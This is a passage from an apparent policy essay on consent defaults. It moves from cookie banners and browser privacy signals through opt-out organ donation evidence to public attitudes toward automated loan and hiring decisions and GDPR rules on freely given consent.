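There is much less evidence for learned futility. Kormylo and Adjerid cite work by Choi and colleagues (2018) that links privacy fatigue to feelings of lost control and futility. To test whether a sense of futility leads people to accept, researchers would have to vary whether refusing works, for instance by repeating the request the next day to half of those who refuse. Neither experiment did this. Participants in Farronato and colleagues' study mostly said they accepted because they trusted the site (38.6%), found accepting convenient (21.9%) or wanted the site to work properly (17.6%).

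People could still have good reason to feel that refusing is futile. If refusing only postpones the next request, agreeing is the easiest way to stop being asked. Many American bank customers agreed to overdraft coverage to stop the marketing. Lawmakers don't need a better experiment before requiring that a refusal last as long as an acceptance.

### Signals that refuse on the user's behalf

A browser could spare its user the banners by sending the same answer to every site. Several browsers once offered this in a setting called Do Not Track, which attached a refusal of tracking to every request for a web page. Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, traces its failure partly to an argument about defaults. Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would have the setting on by default, and advertisers objected that the refusal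 was then Microsoft's choice, not the user's. An advertising trade body advised companies that they need not honour it. An editor of the Do Not Track standard wrote a patch that made a widely used web server ignore the signal from that browser.

The signal had no legal force. A California law that took effect in 2014 required websites only to disclose how they responded to it, and according to Zimmeck most disclosed that they did not respect it.

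Many American states require companies to treat its successor, the Global Privacy Control signal, as an opt-out from the sale or sharing of personal data, or from targeted advertising. But Colorado does not allow a browser that comes installed on a new device to send such a signal by default, because a default would not be the user's "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice".

The usual objection to opt-out consent is that a default does not express a choice. Colorado applies this objection to refusals, so a person there who never opens the settings has not validly refused. But American privacy law mostly lets companies use people's data for advertising until they object, so companies may carry on as though that person had agreed. If a default cannot express a refusal, it cannot express agreement either, and the law still has to decide what happens when people stay silent.

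To get round this, Zimmeck proposes that browsers could send the signal from the start on products whose makers advertise them as protecting privacy, since people who buy them have arguably chosen the protection. This is plausible for someone who bought a phone because of the advertising, but less so for someone who wanted the camera. California will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal by 2027, which should make it easier to find. That matters because people rarely used the advertising industry's own opt-out, AdChoices, when they had to seek it out. Kormylo and Adjerid cite research in which users had opted out in only 0.23% of American ad impressions.

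### The European proposal for browser signals

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend Article 22, included a binding consent signal. Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR, and Article 88b would have required websites to respect a machine-readable yes or no. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, explains that users could have set their preferences in a browser, an operating system or a specialised program. The proposal exempted news media to protect their advertising income. It did not let users refuse all tracking at once, and they would have managed their answers website by website.

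The proposal would have offered less than the single setting in Farronato and colleagues' model. Most of the modelled gain comes from not having to decide again for each site, and people who managed their answers site by site would still have had to make some decisions. The time saved would have depended on how well the software filled in the answers.

Consumer and privacy groups still supported the measure. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, called it one of the few in the package that simplified anything for consumers. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, argued that signals would protect people's rights better than "consent-banner privacy theatre" and would also help media companies that depend on advertising.

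Industry disagreed, and a joint statement on the website of BSA, a software trade association, called centralised consent complex and unfeasible. Google wanted Article 88b deleted because it relied on a "proven-failed architecture", according to a passage quoted in Heer's (2026) *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*. Do Not Track did fail, but websites could ignore it, whereas the Commission's proposal would have required most of them to comply. According to PPC Land, the privacy group noyb replied that Google had assumed a central kill switch for advertising, which the Commission never proposed.

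The governments sided with the critics. Their October 2026 negotiating position deletes both articles, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The position keeps the ePrivacy Directive and lists six purposes for which websites need no consent, including counting their audience and measuring adverts matched only to the page's content. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions even to that, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

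A waiting period between requests could save people a lot of time. If someone visits the same 53 sites every week, and every site asks again each week after being refused, answering the banners at 7.34 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours a year. If each site may ask only once every four months, it takes about 20 minutes. The rule does not reduce requests from sites that people visit for the first time, and the list of exempt purposes reduces the number of questions by taking the choice away. But the comparison suggests that much of the trouble with banners comes from sites asking again after people refuse.

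None of this is law yet, and the signal could still come back in the final negotiations. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart in early October. noyb's *Open Letter* (2026), which had 19 initial signatories, calls for an end to the banners.

### One preference for a loan and a job

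A phone could in principle also store a standing answer to whether software may make decisions about its owner. Cookie choices varied far more between people than between sites, which seems encouraging, but every banner asks nearly the same question. Loan and job applications have less in common. Someone with simple finances might want software to decide on a loan, because it answers in a minute, but want a person to judge their job interview. Someone with a mistake in their credit file and a dull CV might want the reverse.

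Whether a standing answer is worth having depends on how much trouble it saves. Suppose that answering a request costs a person *c* in time, that the standing answer would be wrong in a share *m* of cases, and that each wrong answer does harm worth *h*. A standing answer is then better than asking each time if

*c* > *m* × *h*

At $36 an hour, the time spent on a cookie banner is worth about 7 cents. If a standing answer to cookie requests is wrong one time in ten, it is still better than being asked each time, as long as each mistake costs less than about 73 cents. A minute spent thinking about a loan form is worth 60 cents. At the same error rate, a standing answer is worse than being asked if each mistake costs more than $6, and a wrongly refused mortgage would cost far more than that.

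A middle course is to let people give one answer for each kind of decision, such as credit, work, housing or insurance. The coalition that wants the cookie signal back asks for something similar: signals that bind each company for each purpose, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*. A person could also set a standing answer and change it on a particular form, which makes the signal a default that the applicant has chosen.

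A standing refusal would be safer than a standing consent. Someone who has refused in advance gets a loan officer, if the lender has one, and can still tick the box to consent if three days is too long to wait. A standing consent would authorise decisions by companies the person has never heard of, using data and criteria that nobody has described yet, which would be hard to count as "specific" and "informed" consent under the GDPR. But a standing refusal could hurt job applicants, because an employer might notice the signal before reading the application and quietly prefer candidates who did not send one.

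### From banners to automated decisions

Requests to let software decide would usually be rarer than cookie banners, and more would be at stake, so the evidence on repetition is a weak reason to expect people to accept without thinking on a mortgage form. Even with banners, repetition had only small effects in the experiments, and people who had to make an active choice hardly changed their answers.

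The evidence on obstruction is more worrying because the effect does not depend on fatigue. Participants seem to have paid more attention on the directed visits, when they closed fewer banners, yet hiding "reject" removed at least as large a share of refusals there as in ordinary browsing. Higher stakes should help mortgage applicants who know about a second screen, since few of them would skip it to save four seconds. But an applicant who sees only "accept" and "more options" may not realise that the options include a loan officer.

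Some people would get these requests often. Someone who is out of work might send a hundred applications in a few months, and if every employer asked for consent to automated screening, the hundredth request would probably get about as much thought as a cookie banner. Drivers and couriers whose apps use software to allocate work could face such a request every day. A standing answer for each kind of decision would save these people time, but they would also be hurt most if a refusal counted against them.

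## What opt-out organ donation shows about silence treated as consent

Many governments treat silence as consent to organ donation after death, although a website in the EU may not treat a closed cookie banner as consent. Under an opt-out law, an adult who never fills in a form counts as a willing donor, a rule known as deemed consent. Several countries have had such laws for years, so researchers can study what happens in hospitals when a potential donor never recorded a choice.

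### The experiment and the registers

*Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an online experiment, first published in 2003, that is behind much of the enthusiasm for opt-out laws. White and colleagues cite this experiment, in which 42% of people agreed to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when they had to choose. The 161 participants could change the default answer with one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap between opt-in and opt-out.

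The group with no default allows a rough check on Goldin and Reck's formula for consistent choosers. The formula divides the share who said yes when the default was no by the combined share who went against either default, which gives 42 / (42 + 18), or 70%. That is nine points below the 79% who agreed when they had to choose. If 79% of the whole group wanted to donate, then the default decided the answer for 40 of every 100 people, and 37 of those 40 wanted to donate. They would have been more likely to want to donate than the people who ignored the default.

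The nine-point difference between 79% and 70% could easily be due to chance. With about 54 people in each of the three groups, the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way on the 79% and wider on the 70%. The participants also weren't signing anything. *In the Literature* (2005), a medical ethics journal's commentary on the experiment, noted the small sample too.

A default can leave a willing donor's organs unused or let surgeons take an unwilling person's organs. Johnson and Goldstein estimated both errors from the 79% of people who agreed to donate when they had to choose without a default. On their figures, for every 100 people, opt-in counts at least 37 willing donors as refusing, and opt-out counts at least three unwilling people as consenting. Requiring everyone to choose does not remove the problem. When Virginia required an answer, more than 24% declined to state a preference.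 Johnson and Goldstein think many people have no settled wish about donation until someone asks, in which case a default may have no hidden preference to match.

The gap between countries' registers was larger still. In opt-in countries, Johnson and Goldstein counted everyone who had opted in as consenting. In opt-out countries, they counted everyone who had not opted out. The rate in the opt-in countries was 4% in Denmark, 12% in Germany, 17% in the UK and 28% in the Netherlands. Among the seven opt-out countries, it was 86% in Sweden and at least 98% in the rest.

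These figures are easy to misread, because most of the "consent" in the opt-out countries is silence. Putting Germany's 12% and Austria's 99.98% into the formula would imply that 99.8% of consistent choosers want to donate. But the formula only works if two similar groups face the same question, and most Austrians had probably never thought about that question.

### From the register to the operating theatre

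Johnson and Goldstein also compared the number of people whose organs surgeons used. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people a year under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of 16%. Another team, using a single year and more countries from Eastern Europe, estimated a difference of 56%. Both are far smaller than the gap between the registers, where even the closest opt-in and opt-out countries differed threefold.

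A donation depends on more than a name on the register. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, says fewer than 1% of people there die in circumstances that allow it. Usually the patient is in intensive care, and doctors either suspect brain death or plan to withdraw treatment and expect the heart to stop soon afterwards. A doctor has to recognise the possibility and refer the patient. A specialist nurse then checks the register and talks to the family.

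According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2025), doctors suspected brain death in 1,883 patients in the year to March 2025, tested 72% of them for it and referred 99% as potential donors. Another 5,503 patients met the criteria for donation after the heart stops, and doctors referred 93% of them. Families agreed to donation in 69% of the conversations about brain-dead patients and 53% of the others. When families agreed, 93% of the brain-dead patients and 73% of the others became donors. Donation sometimes fell through at this stage because the patient did not die quickly enough after treatment ended or had no organ that surgeons could use.

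The default mainly affects the conversation with the family, but it does not determine the outcome. Staff consult the family under a soft opt-out, where the family has the final say, but not under a hard one. All four UK nations have soft opt-outs, as do the Netherlands and, since June 2025, Ireland. Under England's law, relatives are there to support the decision the dead person made in life, but in practice staff will not go ahead if relatives refuse.

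NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) divides the UK conversations of that year by what the dead person had done.

| What the person had done | Conversations | Family agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes, on the register or otherwise | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| Nothing, so the law deemed consent | 1,003 | 48.2% |
| Said no | 316 | 0% |
| Nothing, and the law did not deem consent (children, for example) | 300 | 37.7% |

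Families did not treat silence as a decision. They refused donation in more than half of the cases where consent was deemed, and agreed only ten percentage points more often than in cases where consent was neither expressed nor deemed. (The comparison is loose because the latter group includes children.) If families had accepted deemed consent as often as expressed consent, the overall consent rate would have been about 72%, not 59%. The gap remained the following year, when families refused donation in 602 of 1,092 cases of deemed consent and overruled 167 people who had expressed consent (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2026).

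The same pattern appears under American opt-in rules. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures in which the organ recovery rate from suitable brain-dead patients was 33 to 44 percentage points higher when the patient had registered. The gap overstates the effect of registering, because people who favour donation are more likely to register and often have relatives who favour it too.

### Why families discount silence

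McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*, interviewed relatives whom staff had approached about donation. Most felt that the decision was theirs, whatever the dead person had done. They generally took an entry on the register as a positive decision, but did not see deemed consent as a real choice. They more often considered whether their relative would have wanted the surgery than whether the relative would have wanted to save lives. They also used their own values to overturn consent, most often when it was deemed.

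The same thing had happened in Wales, which changed its law in December 2015. In the first 18 months, relatives overrode 18 of 46 deemed consents but only 13 of 102 expressed ones (Noyes, Mclaughlin and colleagues, 2019, *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation*).

Some members of the public anticipated this. In interviews reported in *If I donate my organs it's a gift*, people who intended to register a yes under the new law called deemed consent "wishy washy". They wanted to leave their families no room to interfere and to spare them a hard choice. On this view, silence is a poor way to express consent, even for someone who wants to donate.

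The families' scepticism is partly justified, because relatives who hear that the dead person "consented" by doing nothing learn very little about that person. But relatives are not neutral judges of someone else's wishes, and some of the people they speak for did want to donate.

### England and the Netherlands after the switch

England's opt-out law took effect on 20 May 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, and the government postponed the public information campaign indefinitely. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, used the national audit of deaths in intensive care and emergency departments. Families in England agreed to donation in 68.3% of conversations in April to June 2019 and in 63.2% four years later. The rate had been rising for a decade before that.

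O'Neill and colleagues blame the pandemic more than the law, mainly because the rate in Wales fell by a similar amount, from 63.6% to 56.3%, when its law was already years old. That is a fair argument that the law didn't cause the decline, but it isn't evidence that the law helped. The decline also continued well past the pandemic. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports an English rate of 57% in 2025, the lowest in more than a decade. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019, 1,043 in 2020 and 1,207 in 2025.

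Jansen and colleagues suspect falling trust in the National Health Service is part of the explanation. They found a correlation of 0.73 between public opinion of the service and family consent. However, both have fallen since 2020, and any two measures that fall over the same period will correlate.

The Netherlands switched to an opt-out system in July 2020 and tried to get an answer from every adult. People could register a yes, register a no, or leave the decision to their next of kin or another named person. The register lists those who did not respond as having "no objection". By January 2026, 34% had said yes, 31% had said no, 11% had left the decision to someone else and 24% were listed as having no objection.

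The Dutch switch to opt-out led to large changes in the donor register. Among potential donors, the share with no entry fell from 52% in 2017 to 6% in 2025, while the share who had registered a no rose from 16% to 39%. Yet the consent rate across all potential donors was 33.8% in 2017–2019 and 35.8% in 2022–2025, a difference that could be due to chance. (The published table swaps the two periods, as the yearly patient counts show.) Families declined in more than half of the "no objection" cases, much as in England.

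The consent rate that Dutch officials track among families rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025. But staff no longer approach many of the families of people who registered a no, so those refusals dropped out of the calculation. The increase therefore greatly overstates the reform's effect.

### Why studies of many countries disagree

Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014), in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, compared 48 countries from 2000 to 2012, 25 with opt-out laws and 23 with opt-in. They excluded countries that changed their law during that period, and controlled for income, hospital beds, road deaths and the share of Catholics. Opt-out countries averaged 14.24 deceased donors per million people, and opt-in countries 9.98. Opt-in countries had more living donors, who mostly give a kidney, at 9.36 per million against 5.49. Opt-out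 countries still transplanted more kidneys overall, 28.32 per million against 22.43.

Countries with opt-out laws may also differ from other countries in ways that affect donation. Shepherd and colleagues tried to account for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside factor that affects the law and can affect the outcome only through the law. Their factors were a country's legal tradition and how much its people volunteer, help strangers and give to charity. Generosity to strangers probably affects organ donation in other ways too, so their conclusion that the law causes the difference in donation seems too strong.

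*Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) covers 16 opt-out countries and 10 opt-in countries. Ten of the opt-out countries had a Catholic majority, compared with two of the opt-in countries, and all five countries with a common-law tradition had opt-in. With so much overlap, statistics cannot cleanly separate the effect of the law from that of religion or legal culture.

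Supporters of opt-out most often cite Spain, which had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, according to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*. But Spain's legal framework resembles England's, and McLaughlin and colleagues found that Spanish families are as involved as English ones. Critics point out that Spanish donation rose only about ten years after the opt-out law, once the country had put transplant coordinators in its hospitals. Shepherd and colleagues reply that the law could still have had a delayed effect and may have prompted the other changes, but one country's history is not enough to tell whether it did.

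Studying countries that switch avoids some of these problems. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) followed 24 countries from 2000 to 2023, six of which switched to opt-out. They compared the change in donor numbers in those six with the change over the same years in the 18 that kept opt-in. The table gives the estimated effect of switching, in donors per million people a year. An asterisk marks estimates that are unlikely to be due to chance.

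| Country | Switched | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

Under opt-out laws, the average gain in deceased donors was about 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss of living donors, about 29%, was distinguishable from zero, and Güntürkün and colleagues call it a crowding-out effect. They think people under an opt-out law believe the shortage is solved. In their survey of 435 people, Austrians, who have opt-out, were less willing than Germans, who have opt-in, to give an organ while alive to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give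 one to a close relative.

Felder and Abbasi offer a different explanation, which is that fewer patients need to ask a relative if the law produces more organs from the dead. They attribute about half of the gap in living donation to this. Their explanation depends on a real increase in deceased donors, which the switching countries mostly did not have, whereas Güntürkün and colleagues' explanation requires only that people believe there has been one.

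The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Half of the six switches came within a year or so of the start of the pandemic, which cut living kidney transplants especially sharply. The countries that kept opt-in also went through the pandemic, but the UK may have been hit harder. Countries also choose when to switch, often because they are worried about donation, and hospitals may need years to make use of extra donors. For reasons like these, the main comparison of 69 countries in *Deceased by default* (Golsteyn and Verhagen, 2021) excludes those that switched. The paper found more transplants from deceased donors in opt-out countries, but much smaller differences in how many patients died waiting for a kidney or liver.

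Even within one country, the measured effect of opt-out depends on the comparison. Wales gains 4.92 donors per million compared with a set of opt-in countries around the world, but the gain is harder to see against the rest of the UK. Welsh families agreed in 61.0% of cases in the first 18 months of the law, up from 45.8% in 2014/15, but that had been an unusually bad year, and consent elsewhere in the UK had also risen, from 58.6% to 63.1%. A later analysis with 33 months of data, which O'Neill and colleagues cite, concluded that the Welsh law had raised consent.

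Taken together, these studies support at most a modest effect on donors, far smaller than the 60-point gap between the registers. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review for policymakers, similarly concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many, including hospitals' capacity.

### Is silence a way of consenting?

Opt-out systems go by several names, including presumed consent, deemed consent and deemed authorisation (Williams, O'Donovan and Wilkinson, *Presumed Dissent?*). Defenders of these systems make at least three different claims: that silence can itself be consent, that most people who stay silent would have agreed, and that their agreement isn't needed. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

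Silence is sometimes consent, usually called tacit consent. If an editor writes to a contributor, "I'll print this on Friday unless I hear from you", and the contributor reads it and does not reply, the contributor has agreed. But the silence counts as consent because the contributor knew what it would mean, had time to object, and could easily have done so without losing anything.

England's law meets those conditions poorly. The public campaign did not happen as planned. Deemed consent applies to adults who had the capacity to understand it, and nobody has to show that a particular person had heard of it. Saying yes is also easier than saying no. Jansen and colleagues report that about 89% of registrations come through driving licence applications and renewals, whereas people can opt out only on the website or in the health service's app. The Dutch system does better because every adult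 had a chance to answer, though some people who didn't reply may not have opened the letter.

A defender of presumed consent does not have to claim that people consent by staying silent. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to a best guess about what they would want, and the dead cannot answer either. If most people favour donation, presuming a yes will be wrong less often than presuming a no.

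How strongly surveys support presuming that silent people consent depends heavily on the survey. McLaughlin and colleagues put support in principle at about 80%, but only 56% of people were willing to become donors themselves. In the Netherlands, only 52% of people who registered a plain yes or no said yes. If the silent Dutch resemble them, presuming a yes would be right only about half the time. The largest group of the English public, 46%, would consider donation but was unsure about the practicalities, so these people may have no firm wish either way.

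There is a better answer for people who have a wish but never record it. In Felder and Abbasi's model, *v* is how much someone prefers donating to not donating, and is negative for people who would rather not donate. Recording a wish takes time and trouble *c*, so people do it only if their preference, in either direction, is stronger than *c*. Opt-out gains the donations of everyone with *v* between −*c* and *c*. In the model, these silent people do not mind much, so a wrong guess wrongs them only a little. But the model assumes that people know the rule and that recording a wish is equally easy for everyone. In England, those who opt out are mostly not white, and McLaughlin and colleagues found very little understanding of donation in some ethnic minority communities. The model leaves out people with strong religious objections who stay silent because they do not know about the law.

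Presumed consent for organ donation is also hard to justify by comparing it to the treatment of unconscious patients. Doctors guess what an unconscious patient would want because they cannot ask, whereas the state had decades to ask the donor.

The boldest defence of opt-out donation is that taking organs from the dead does not require consent. A dead person cannot feel pain or lose an opportunity, and one donor can supply organs for about three transplants. Some countries already let officials order a post-mortem without anyone's agreement. On this view, the right to opt out is a concession to people who object strongly, and it is inaccurate to describe everyone else as consenting.

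The argument that organ donation doesn't need consent avoids treating silence as consent. But people care while alive about what will happen to their bodies after death, and the law respects wishes of this kind when it enforces a will. The argument also has a political drawback, because some people see donation as a gift. *If I donate my organs it's a gift* takes its title from a participant's remark, which goes on to say that taking them is theft. *Ethical, Psychological and Social Un/certainties in the Face of Deemed Consent* quotes an intensive care consultant who feared that donation would no longer seem a gift. If consent were unnecessary, it would also be hard to justify letting families veto donation.

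England's law borrows from all of these defences. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, say that legislators made the law very soft so that the state would not seem to be "taking" organs. The law tries to honour both the donor's decision and the family's right to override it, and in their view satisfies neither. Staff still need explicit consent for unusual uses, such as rare or novel transplants and research. That limit makes sense if treating silence as consent means guessing what the person wanted, since few people who say nothing have a novel transplant in mind.

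British officials now want families to give silence more weight. NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes* (2026) reports a working group's view that the law alone is not enough to raise consent. According to Parallel Parliament's *Organs* (2026), one of the group's proposals is that staff use affirmative language when they approach families for information to support donation. That might well produce more donors, but it would not provide better evidence of what the dead person wanted.

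### From the donor to the loan applicant

In organ donation, the default changed the number of registered donors far more than the number of actual donors, because the people who had to act on the registrations, such as families, did not believe that silence meant consent. Nobody has that role in a loan application. Under the lender's opt-out form, software treats an unticked box as a signed agreement and sends out a decision a minute later, and the lender has no reason to question whether the applicant meant to consent. A default for automated decisions should therefore affect outcomes almost as much as it affects recorded consent, so the small effects on donor numbers are not reassuring.

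A legislature could restore some of the families' doubt by giving silence less weight than explicit consent. For example, it could allow software to approve applicants who said nothing but not to refuse them. Applicants who had ticked a box to choose the software would get its decision either way. English law already makes a similar distinction, accepting silence as consent for ordinary transplants but not for novel ones.

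Organ donation differs from loan decisions in several ways, most of which make deemed consent harder to defend for loans. A donor is dead when the decision takes effect, while a refused applicant has to live with the result. However, the applicant can also complain.

Other people's lives depend on donation, which changes how bad each kind of mistake is. For the lender, where a false yes was twice as bad as a false no, a default of yes did less harm only if more than two thirds of the silent people would agree. If losing a willing donor is three times as bad as taking an unwilling one, the cut-off falls to a quarter, and even the Dutch figures are well above that. Someone can therefore consistently support opt-out for organs and opt-in for automated decisions without thinking that silence means more in one case than in the other.

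Organ donation is also a single question that a person can answer once for life, usually long before the answer matters. A state that doesn't want to guess people's wishes has to write to millions of them, as the Dutch did, and many will not reply. A lender, by contrast, can ask applicants for consent as they fill in its form.

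## What people know when asked, and what refusing costs them

A lender can ask applicants for consent to automated decisions at the right moment and still get answers that mean little. One applicant may tick the box without knowing that software can turn down a loan. Another may know this but tick it because the wait for a loan officer is three weeks. Cookie banners and donor registers are poor tests of either problem. Visitors usually lose little by refusing cookies, and staying off a donor register does not affect a person's access to a mortgage.

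### Whether people know that software decides

In autumn 2025, 52% of American adults thought that financial companies were using AI to approve or reject loan applications, according to Consumer Reports' nationally representative survey of 4,073 people, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). If anything, this figure overstates awareness, because respondents had just been told that financial companies already use AI. Only 16% said they had experienced an automated credit decision themselves. Consumer Reports thinks AI has probably played a part in people's finances more often than they know. Some respondents may also not count an ordinary credit score as AI.

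People also overrate what they know. In July 2026 researchers asked 5,154 American adults whether they understood the basics of how AI works, and 59% said yes. They then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about the same as tossing a coin. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that daily users were far more confident (82%) but hardly more accurate (49%). A lender would therefore learn very little from a checked box reading "I understand how this system works."

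Firms have a reason not to tell people when they use AI. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found participation about a quarter lower among those told that AI would do the matching than among those told that a human would. A third group, told nothing about who did the matching, took part at about the same rate as the group told it was a human. Perhaps people assume a human unless told otherwise, or perhaps the mention of AI put them off for another reason, such as an expectation of more competition. Either way, an employer that discloses its use of AI may lose applicants to one that doesn't, so few are likely to disclose it voluntarily.

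### Human or machine

When asked in the abstract, most people want a human to decide. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final call on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of each decision altogether. In Britain, 64% reject the use of AI to filter job applications, according to a YouGov poll in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* (August 2026).

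The preference varies a good deal with the decision. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave each of 777 Americans one of four scenarios and asked how acceptable a human decision and an automated one would be. The table shows the share who called each at least somewhat acceptable.

| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
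| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Health insurance premium | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Insurance is the exception: participants found software about as acceptable for setting premiums as for mortgage decisions, but they were much less keen on human decision-makers for insurance than for mortgages. Some worried that insurance employees under pressure to meet quotas would assess people unfairly. Those who favoured humans for mortgages mentioned gig workers and immigrants with short credit histories, whose files they thought a person could judge more sensibly. Those who favoured software thought it would treat everyone alike, while others feared that it would learn discrimination from past records.

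None of these questions mentioned how often either decider makes mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) included error rates for hiring systems. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal.

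Job seekers were 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human made the decision, with AI suggesting or screening beforehand. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 28.5 points. So a system in which a human decides, with a 30% wrongful rejection rate, would be about as popular as software alone with a 10% rate. A right to human re-review after a rejection raised the chance by 16 points, a right to ask for a human from the outset by 13, and an independent bias audit by 7.

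The value applicants placed on the appeal, the opt-out and the audit stayed almost flat as the error rate rose. If they wanted these safeguards only to catch mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common, so Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value the procedure partly for its own sake. They concede that more errors might instead make applicants want the safeguards more but trust the appeal less, so that the two effects cancel. The choices were also hypothetical, and every safeguard was free and caused no delay.

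People also care about speed, but they differ in how much accuracy they would give up for it. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), asked people in the US and UK to choose between a public servant and a faster but less accurate AI program for deciding benefit claims. On average, one week less waiting made up for 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in the American sample and 5 points more in the British one. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants still slightly preferred the public servant.

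In both countries, people claiming benefits at the time were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6 points in the US and by 4 in the UK, where the researchers paid them for guessing correctly. A legislature that picks a default by asking the general public what people who don't state a choice would want is likely to make the same mistake and rely too much on AI.

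### What applicants do when a job is at stake

People can state a preference in a survey without having to act on it. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied about 70,000 people applying for real customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and some to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI, including 65% of those who said in a survey that AI would be bad for them at work.

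This result differs greatly from the polls, but it doesn't show support for automated decisions. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, and the applicants knew that. The AI was also available at any hour, including right after the invitation, while a recruiter had to schedule a time. Applicants who walked in to apply chose the AI 69% of the time, and remote applicants 82%. Some presumably liked the AI, and some just wanted to do the interview sooner.

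The applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a human, possibly because people pick the interviewer they think will see them in the best light. With loans, the same motive could lead people with a mistake in their credit file to choose a human, since they have more to explain than people with spotless records.

### How a refusal becomes expensive

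The lender treats applicants who say no unusually well, but a lender could keep the same consent box and wording and change only what happens after someone refuses. It could let the queue for human review grow, charge for the officer's time, offer those applicants a higher rate, or stop considering them. If people in a hurry to borrow weigh speed against accuracy as the American participants did for benefits, they would accept about seven more wrongful rejections in every hundred applications to avoid a three-week queue.

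European law protects people who refuse mainly by requiring that consent be "freely given". Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone judging consent must take the utmost account of whether a service depends on agreeing to data use that the service doesn't need. Lawyers call this bundled or conditional consent, and under the regulation's preamble it is presumed not to be free. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines give the example of a bank that asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If customers who refused would lose their account or pay a higher fee, the consent is invalid.

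When a lender turns away everyone who refuses an automated decision, the consent it collects is either unnecessary or probably void. If the decision is necessary for the loan contract, the lender can rely on the contract exception instead. If it isn't, the lender has made the loan conditional on something the loan doesn't require.

An imbalance of power, such as an employer has over its staff, makes matters worse because people can feel pressure to agree even when no one threatens them. The guidelines do allow exceptions. In one example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and the employer gives anyone who would rather not appear an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming. Consent is valid in this case because employees can refuse without being worse off.

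American rules are much weaker on this point. Illinois requires applicants' consent before AI can assess a video interview but does not guarantee them another kind of interview. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but, as Wang and colleagues point out, the city's rules do not require employers to provide one. About 8% of the job seekers in their study doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that use it. An employer that treated applications as a sign of acceptance would miss these people's doubts.

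### Consent or pay

The biggest legal dispute over the consequences of refusing consent concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For years, people could use these services only if they accepted tracking for personalised advertising. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta, holding that users who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

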